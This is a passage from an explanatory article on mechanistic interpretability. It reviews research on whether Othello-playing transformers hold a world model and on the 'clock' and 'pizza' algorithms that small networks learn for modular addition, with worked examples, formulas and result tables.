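If the model relied on many unreliable rules, two openings that lead to the same board might get different predictions, because different moves would trigger different rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests for this that use only a model's outputs. The tests represent a game as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A model has recovered the game if it allows exactly the sequences that the game's rules allow.

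They argue that checking whether the next move is legal is a poor test. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn will pick a valid move in more than 99% of states, even though it ignores the state of the board.

Vafa and colleagues instead look at longer continuations. For their compression test, they take two openings that lead to the same board, sample 30 continuations from the model after one opening, and check whether the model also allows them after the other. The model allows a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%, and it fails the pair if it disallows even one of the 30. For their distinction test, they take two different boards and look for continuations that are possible from one but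 not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

They ran these tests on the two models from the original Othello work. They also replaced some of the models' moves with other randomly chosen legal moves and counted how many of the resulting games stayed legal.

| | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
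|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The paper's general conclusion is that the models' world models are much less coherent than they appear. That is true of the championship model, but the model used in most of the probing and editing research passes the paper's tests almost perfectly. This result counts against a crude bag of heuristics whose mistakes depend on the order of moves, but not against rules accurate enough to give the right answer whatever the order, because testing outputs can't distinguish such rules from a single procedure.

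The same paper shows that a probe can succeed on a model that fails these tests. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, given as lists of compass directions. In the model trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But the model's predictions didn't consistently follow this information. In half of the compression tests, it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

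### Learning new tasks

A later paper by some of the same researchers asks what a model does when it has to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a model with a world model should rely on it when generalising from a few examples. They call this tendency an inductive bias, and their test for it works as follows:

1. Make up a task by assigning each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random.
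2. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 move sequences labelled with the number for the board they lead to.
3. Record the model's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 made-up tasks, starting from the same original model each time.

For a board that isn't among the examples, no answer is more correct than another. The test looks only at which sequences get the same prediction as each other:

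R-IB = probability of the same prediction, given the same board

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction, given different boards

R stands for respecting the state and D for distinguishing it. Of three example sequences, the first two reach the same board by different orders of moves, and the third reaches a different board with the same legal moves. The table shows how often three idealised learners would give matching predictions over many tasks.

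| What the learner generalises by | First and second sequences | First and third sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The board | always | half the time |
| The exact order of moves | half the time | half the time |
| The set of legal moves | always | always |

Only the first learner does well on both measures. The second treats identical boards as different, and the third fails to distinguish boards that differ. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

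A transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB, while the same transformer without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. Pretraining therefore gave it no extra tendency to generalise by board, and made it more likely to treat different boards as the same. In four other kinds of network, pretraining raised R-IB but lowered D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal moves. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 if the legal moves were the same and 0.625 if they weren't. All five kinds of network had a lower D-IB when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had the right legal moves.

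### Having a representation and preferring it

These results don't contradict the probing and editing experiments, because a model can have a representation without relying on it when it learns a new task. Probes and edits are applied to a fixed model, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and can use any information in the activations. Othello-GPT's activations must also carry information about which moves were played and which are legal, and with only 100 examples, fine-tuning may use any of this information. Vafa and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing a learning algorithm, not a fixed model.

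The made-up tasks also don't fit well with the kind of representation researchers have found. Othello-GPT encodes the board square by square, so two boards that differ by one disc have similar encodings, and a learner using these encodings would tend to give both boards the same label. The test penalises this because it assigns each board its own random number and treats any two boards as equally different. Similarity could explain a low D-IB, but not a low R-IB, since two sequences that lead to the same board should have the same encoding of it. The transformer's R-IB of about 0.7 suggests that fine-tuning also used information about the moves that led to a board.

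Vafa and colleagues also trained models on more natural tasks. When asked whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. On whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Pretraining on moves gave the model something useful for answering questions about the board, and it is hard to see what that would be if the model had learned only which moves are legal.

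The made-up tasks also covered a narrow range of positions, since all the test sequences came from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. The transformer had 12 layers and was larger than Othello-GPT, and the researchers did not test it by editing its internal representation of the board.

The results still matter despite this objection. People often want to know whether a model has a world model because they hope it will cope with new problems. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. After they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Even if a probe could find the right physical quantities inside that model, the model would be of little use for predicting forces.

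### Several games in one model

Training one model on several games with different rules gives another way to test the two accounts. If the model has a separate collection of local rules for each game, editing its representation of the board in the form used for one game should have little effect on its predictions in another. If the games share a representation, the edits should carry over.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on pairs of games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line, so if a player traps three discs, the middle one keeps its colour. In another, DelFlank, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and a player can move next to any disc of their own colour.

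Editing the model's internal board in either variant worked almost as well with linear probes trained on ordinary Othello as with probes trained on that variant. This is evidence that the games share a board representation. The encodings for NoMidFlip and ordinary Othello differed mainly on squares where the two sets of rules were likely to give different colours.

Many sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the model also needs to keep track of which game it is in. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit: the feed-forward layer in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5, and the feed-forward layer after it. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48% normally went to ordinary Othello moves. Pushing the circuit's activations towards one game or the other could raise this share to 68% or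 reduce it to 1%. Doing the same to the next most important head in layer 5 made no difference.

So the model has a shared board and a small mechanism that adjusts for the rules, which looks more like one board-tracking procedure than many local rules. But the experiments don't show how the model computes flips in either game, and many local rules could still produce a shared board.

The model keeps track of a second board when doing so improves its predictions and largely drops it otherwise. Some long sequences are legal in both Othello and DelFlank, but they are extremely rare in DelFlank games. Of 20 million random games, about 19 would still be legal in both at move 10. On such sequences, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. This fits the finding that models often recover just enough of the board to get the legal moves right.

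### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues argue that a world model should also capture how states change, so decoding states is not enough. They examined Othello-GPT's activations on games containing an illegal move. Linear probes after layer 5 could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping none of the opponent's discs, and moving out of turn.

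They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, relative to the usual shift at that stage of a legal game, and compares the four moves before a given point with the four moves from that point on. After an illegal move, the shifts tend to be smaller than usual. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, the detector scores the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the method to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into simpler parts, raised this to about 75%.

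These results don't favour either account. Othello-GPT is trained to predict legal moves, so its activations should distinguish legal moves from illegal ones however it identifies them. An illegal move also creates a game unlike any in the training data, which could disrupt either a single procedure or a collection of rules. Cao and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and leave causal tests to future work.

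### What counts as a world model

Part of the disagreement arises because these researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. Chawla and colleagues define it representationally, requiring only an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state. They distinguish this from the sense common in reinforcement learning (training by reward), an explicit model of how actions change the state. Other researchers add requirements about use, behaviour or learning.

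| What a world model requires | Does Othello-GPT, trained on random games, qualify? |
|---|---|
| Activations from which one can reconstruct the state (Chawla and colleagues) | Yes |
| A representation that the model uses for its predictions (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, though perhaps not for every prediction |
| Allowing exactly the continuations that the rules allow (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Very nearly |
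| A tendency to generalise by state on new tasks (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) | A similar transformer did poorly on versions of one opening |
| Capturing the rules by which states change (Cao and colleagues) | Unclear |

Someone who uses the first definition and someone who uses the fourth can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model. More experiments won't settle the disagreement, because the choice of definition depends on what one wants the term for. The stricter definitions make more sense for anyone who plans to use a model on tasks it wasn't trained for.

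Part of the dispute is about the network itself. To test whether some predictions bypass the model's internal board, researchers could overwrite the board directions with uninformative values late in the game. If the model still found the legal moves, it would have a way of finding them that doesn't depend on the board. The existing edits show only that the board has an influence. It is harder to say what would show that the model computes the board with a patchwork of rules. Researchers would need to know whether rules like neuron 421's form a compact method that works on every line or a long list whose errors usually cancel out. Either is possible, because more than half of the neurons in layer 5 still lack a good short description.

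## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

The dispute over Othello is hard to settle partly because nobody has written out either procedure in full. Modular addition is simpler because each of the two rival algorithms fits on a few lines, and they predict different logits for the same sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the first algorithm from a trained transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then reported a second algorithm in very similar networks and named both.

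Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, the modulus, so the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the modulus. For example, a meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible pairs of numbers, and the network gives a logit to every candidate answer. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2.

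### Numbers on a circle

Many networks trained on this task develop embeddings that form circles. For modulus n, a circle places the number a at the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, such as 0 and 1. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, w is 30° and the numbers have the same neighbours as on a clock face. With frequency 5, w is 150°, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own two dimensions of the embedding.

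Both algorithms start from the points for a and b and end by comparing a result with the point for each candidate answer c. They differ in how they combine the two points.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gets the cosine and sine of the total by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The logit for each candidate c is then

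cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

This is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 0 + 1 modulo 12 at frequency 1, the two points are (1, 0) and (0.87, 0.5), and the formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the point for 1. For 10 + 3, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the formulas again give (0.87, 0.5). In both cases, the right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, score cos 30°, or 0.87.

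The pizza algorithm doesn't multiply the inputs together. It averages the two points instead, which gives

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint is half the angle for a + b, so the algorithm has to double it. For 0 and 1, the midpoint is at 15°, which doubles to 30°, the angle of 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also sum to 1. Their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is 30° again. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 therefore lie on one line through the centre. The algorithm is named after the region closest to that line, which consists of two opposite slices of the disc.

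Doubling an angle takes a non-linear step, but absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin(w(a+b))

For 0 and 1, the midpoint is (0.93, 0.25) and the left-hand sides are 0.68 and 0.35. The point (0.68, 0.35) is at about 27°, and the nearest number on the circle is 1, at 30°. An MLP can compute absolute values easily with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

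The last step is the same as in the clock, and the logit for c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint vector, which is 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks to 0 as they move to opposite sides of the circle. The table shows its effect modulo 12 at frequency 1.

| Pair | Right answer | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
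|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but that pair has a different correct answer. The pizza algorithm gives every candidate answer a score of 0 for both pairs, so it can't identify the correct one.

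A network's logit for the right answer should depend on how far apart a and b are on the circle if it runs the pizza algorithm, but not if it runs the clock algorithm.

### Why several frequencies help

Even the clock works better with more than one frequency. With modulus 113, the numbers are so close together on a circle that some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. Nanda and colleagues give the example of an answer off by 8, which scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so if the network adds the two scores, the wrong answer's total falls far below the right one's. Other wrong answers score well at both frequencies, and further frequencies can lower their totals too.

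In the pizza algorithm, using several frequencies also makes up for short midpoints. Changing the frequency rearranges the numbers around the circle, so a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another. In the modulo 12 example, frequency 5 swaps the two pairs' scores for the right answer. The pair 0 and 1 now gets 0.26, and the pair 10 and 3 gets 0.97, so both pairs have the same total over the two circles.

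This does not help with 1 and 7. They are opposite at every odd frequency, and at even frequencies 2 and 8 share the same point, so the wrong answer 2 always ties with the right answer 8. The problem arises because 12 is even. With an odd prime modulus, which researchers usually choose, no two numbers are exactly opposite at any frequency. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44 with modulus 59. For numbers that differ by 10, the pizza formula gives the right answer scores of 0.03, 0.93 and 0.13 at these frequencies, so the high score at frequency 17 makes up for the two low ones.

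### The clock in a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. They named the algorithm they found "Fourier multiplication", after the mathematical method of breaking a signal into waves. Their main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Much of their evidence came from reading the weights. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits had ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. A sum of five clock formulas, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

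Ablations supported this account. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) fell by 70%, apparently because the rest of the logits had been noise.

The clock algorithm multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do. A head multiplies the content it takes from each number by a weight. In this network the weights were waves in a and b, close to 0.5 plus a multiple of cos wa − cos wb (with some sine terms). Multiplying a weight that depends on a by content that comes from b produces terms such as cos wa · cos wb.

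Two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two only strengthened the embeddings. The MLP must therefore have computed the products at the remaining three frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how.

They used their account to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Their network fitted its training data early but did not do well on other pairs until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). To see what happened in between, they tracked the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, and the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed from the logits.

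The network memorised the data in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but removing the key frequencies harmed its performance more and more. The network was gradually adopting the general algorithm, even on examples it had already memorised. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only in the next phase, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok. The abrupt improvement on new pairs thus followed a gradual change inside the network, which the researchers could measure only because they knew which frequencies to look for.

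### A network that breaks the clock's predictions

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary learned attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network. Model A had constant attention, so every head always gave a and b the same weight. With constant weights, a head can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them. Both models learned circular embeddings. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but Model A is the pizza.)

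The researchers first looked at gradients, which measure how much a logit responds to small changes in each embedding. In the clock, the effect of moving a's point depends on where b's point is, and vice versa, so the two gradients usually differ. In the pizza, only the average of the points matters, so the gradients are identical. "Gradient symmetricity" is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, where 100% means they always point in the same direction. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

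The score for Model A rules out the clock but is weak evidence for the pizza. Apart from a connection that lets one embedding skip the attention layer, Model A's design guarantees that its later layers receive only the sum of the two embeddings, so almost any algorithm it learned would have had symmetric gradients. Model B's score of 33% is strong evidence against a pure pizza, but it doesn't match a pure clock either. A pure clock would score zero, because its formula gives each pair a similarity of cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

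The second measure tests the prediction about distance:

distance irrelevance = average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference / spread of the correct logits among all pairs

"Spread" means standard deviation, and the correct logit is the one for the right answer. In an ideal pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the measure is 0. If the difference is unrelated to the correct logit, the measure is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat this measure as decisive for identifying a pizza. But a high score doesn't identify a clock. They also trained a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It tended to score very high as well, but its pattern of logits differed from the clock's.

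In the most precise test, the researchers replaced Model A's embeddings with a version that kept only one circle, then compared the resulting logits for all answers, right and wrong, with the predictions of the two formulas.

| Frequency of the remaining circle | Variance explained by the pizza formula | Variance explained by the clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
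| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The clock and pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), which explains why the clock formula reaches 75%, so that figure is not evidence that Model A partly runs the clock algorithm. With only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for input pairs with certain differences, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Model B's accuracy with only one circle did not depend on the difference.

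The most useful evidence came from gradients and from the sizes of the logits. None of the evidence came from probes, which would have distinguished the algorithms poorly because both have circular embeddings and both produce MLP values that track cos(w(a+b)). The two models give the same answers, but their logits for those answers vary in different ways. Logits are outputs, so anyone who can see them can check whether they vary with distance without examining the network's internals.

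### When networks switch algorithms

Models A and B are the two ends of a range. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks in between, using this formula for the attention weights:

attention used = α · learned attention + (1 − α) · constant attention

They call α the attention rate, which is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. In one-layer networks of width 128 (the number of dimensions in the residual stream), low rates mostly gave pizzas and high rates mostly gave clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them. When the researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512, the change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks.

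The researchers propose that networks tend to use whichever mechanism for multiplying or doubling is stronger. The clock relies on attention to multiply, so it becomes harder to learn as the learned part of attention shrinks. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable but improves attention much less, because a head still gives each token a single number as its weight. Wide networks therefore tend to learn the pizza unless attention is strong. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it separately.

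It does predict, however, that a wide enough network should sometimes learn the pizza even with full attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with an attention rate of 1 and, after several attempts, found one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The design did not force this network to add its embeddings, so it could have learned the clock, but by both measures it learned the pizza.

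Some networks had scores between those of clock and pizza networks, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with full attention, but the pattern faded as training went on.

The results also cover only some of the algorithms that networks learn. By the researchers' criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms used by those networks for later work.

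### Inside the MLP step

In the pizza account, the MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this mainly by running the MLP on every input and checking the outputs. This shows what the MLP computes, but not how its several hundred neurons compute it together. They described one possible method, which uses four absolute values, but noted that trained networks used something more complicated.

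Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined the weights of networks with constant attention and found that almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Each of these neurons responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and adds most to the logits of answers at twice that angle. In the example modulo 12, a neuron that responds most to midpoints at 15° would add most to the logit for 1, at 30°, and so would a neuron that responds most to midpoints at 195°.

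A single neuron of this kind is a crude guide, because it responds to any midpoint within 90° of its preferred direction. But the preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the errors largely cancel when the network adds up the contributions. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact solution:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

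The integral runs over a full turn. The angle φ sets a neuron's preferred direction, the ReLU term is its activation, and the second cosine is its weight on the logit for c. Multiplying both sides by the length of the midpoint vector restores the pizza algorithm's extra factor. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so Yip and colleagues interpret each neuron as one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the integral.

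In their main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. This limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, but any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights. A list of outputs can't provide such a guarantee because it has to include every input it covers.

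The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles. Only 54 of the 100 passed the researchers' test for evenly spread directions, so the cancellation is probably less complete in many networks than in the main one.

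In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubling and even spread in a simpler network that adds its two inputs and passes the sum through a single hidden layer. They then replaced the trained network's ReLU function without changing any weights. The network remained 100% accurate with the absolute value, but its accuracy fell to 4.1% with a linear function, which is about chance for modulus 23. Since ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, this supports the claim that the absolute value is the part of ReLU that matters.

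Their analysis also predicts which wrong answers get the highest logits. If the network squares its values instead of using ReLU and has a full set of frequencies, the logits have one peak at a + b and two more, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 7, the strongest wrong answers would be 6 and 14. The clock formula would not produce these false peaks, which come from the squared version of the pizza's distance factor.

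### A second circle for opposite pairs

A pizza network has another way to handle pairs that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle in Model A had a partner with twice the angle between neighbouring numbers. They call it an "accompanying pizza". It averages the two points on the partner circle and compares the result directly with the points for the candidate answers, with the sign reversed. Since the angles are already doubled, this takes no non-linear step. The resulting score is

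−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For opposite numbers, w(a−b) is 180° and the right answer scores 1. For numbers close together, the score is negative, so the partner circle helps only if its weight is too small to outweigh the main circle. The next table uses modulus 12 again and, as an illustration, gives the partner half the main circle's weight.

| Pair | Main circle | Partner circle | Main circle plus half of partner |
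|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| 10 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The pair 1 and 7 now has a clear answer, because the partner circle gives the wrong answer 2 a score of −1. The combined score for the right answer also varies much less. With these weights, it stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, much like the clock's constant score.

Zhong and colleagues thought the partner circles mattered little in the finished network, because the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. When Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to the full logits of their constant-attention network, the clock formula fit better. They then isolated the part of the logits that comes from the |x| half of ReLU. The table gives R², the share of variance each formula explains.

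| Logits | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Absolute-value part only | 0.99 | 0.85 |

They traced the difference to doubled frequencies in the neurons' inputs, which add a term of the same form as the accompanying pizza. In the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of neurons. Zhong and colleagues' test had favoured the pizza formula so strongly because isolating a main circle also removed its partner at the doubled frequency.

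A close fit between the clock formula and a network's full logits can't show that the network multiplies its inputs, as the clock requires. A network with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply, fits the formula even better than Nanda and colleagues' network, where a sum of clock formulas explained 95% of the variance in the logits. This weakens one piece of the original evidence for the clock. Two later papers from 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues' *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed clocks and pizzas do the same thing.

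## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same data. If so, working out one network's algorithm may reveal little about other networks trained on the same task. A group based mainly at McGill University has made two separate arguments against this conclusion.

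In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas both carry out one more abstract algorithm. That could be true even if the circuits differ in detail. In a later paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are the same, because networks that supposedly run the clock form the pizza's disc of midpoints.

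### Finding a sum from its remainders

The abstract algorithm is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, 3 and 4 have no common factor and their product is 12, so the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11.

Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Dividing by 3 gives three cosets: {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. Dividing by 4 gives four smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, one can add their remainders. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer lies in {1, 4, 7, 10}. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 after wrapping around, so the answer also lies in {1, 5, 9}. The answer is therefore 1, the only number in both cosets.

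A network can do this with circles. At frequency 4, consecutive numbers are 120° apart, so the twelve numbers fall on three points, one for each remainder after division by 3. At frequency 3, they fall on four points. The table applies the clock formula to 10 + 3.

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 4 | Score at frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
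| 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any other | −0.5 | 0 or −1 | −0.5 or −1.5 |

A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on a circle. With modulus 13 and frequency 4, neighbours differ by 3. When the right answer is 1, the closest numbers, 4 and 11, score 0.89, and the next closest, 7 and 8, score 0.57. Adding the scores at frequencies 3 and 4 gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answer about 1, almost the same as with modulus 12.

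The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is a template for an algorithm in which the network uses a few random frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing a + b. The network adds their contributions, and the answer in the most of these cosets gets the highest logit.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. For modulus n, suppose that the number of frequencies m satisfies

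m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by more than δm, where m is also the highest possible score. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 59 needs five frequencies and a modulus of 5,900 needs only nine. The number of frequencies needed is O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The proof uses the clock's scores, without the pizza's distance factor, so it does not strictly cover pizzas. But when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

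### How much the template rules out

A unifying description is informative only if a network could solve the task without fitting it. "Returns the right sum", for example, fits every successful network, so it doesn't explain how any of them computes the sum.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem passes this test, mainly because of what it implies about frequencies. It would not fit a network that stored a table of answers, or one whose number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus. Networks of the second kind exist. With a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, networks use every available frequency, about half as many as the modulus. For example, the network that He and colleagues analysed in their 2026 paper on modular addition uses all 11 frequencies for modulus 23. McCracken and colleagues found that adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the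 number to a handful, but they do not know why.

The claim about cosets is much looser. With a prime modulus, an approximate coset is an arc of the circle, of any length. Any neuron whose input is a wave of one frequency is active on some arc, so it automatically fits the claim. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem about neurons and approximate cosets. Most of their experiments therefore support the claim that neurons follow waves, which earlier researchers had made in other terms.

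Cosets lead to a distinct prediction only when the modulus is composite. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with modulus 66 and found that every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. This is only limited evidence for the analogy with the theorem, because networks with such moduli often learned just one of these frequencies alongside others that give no exact cosets. The theorem requires intersecting at least two sets of exact cosets.

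The template also doesn't specify how a neuron comes to respond to a + b. Attention might multiply the inputs, or the MLP might double the angle of their midpoint. Zhong and colleagues distinguish clock from pizza by this step, so the argument from a shared template doesn't address their distinction.

### Disc, torus or circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do address this step. They examine the values that the first MLP layer computes just before it applies ReLU, and they model each neuron as a sum of two waves:

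N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. The clock requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, but the formula contains no such product.

They then group all the neurons that share a frequency. For each input pair, the group's values define a point, and the points for all pairs together form a shape. Their theorem says which shape to expect:

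- If the two phases are equal in every neuron, each value is a weighted sum of cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the points form the pizza's disc.
- If the phases are independent, each value depends on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. The points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which has one angle for a and another for b.

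If a clock's attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and the points would form a circle rather than either of the other two shapes. Two comparisons with modulus 12 and frequency 1 distinguish the three possibilities.

| Input pairs | Disc | Torus | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 (same answer) | different points | different points | same point |
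| 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 (different answers) | same point | different points | different points |

In networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that two principal components, the directions along which the points vary most, explained over 99% of the variance. This rules out a torus, which needs four dimensions, but not the clock, because a circle, like a disc, lies in a plane. More importantly, the points in the supposed clock fill a disc, as midpoints do, instead of collapsing onto a ring.

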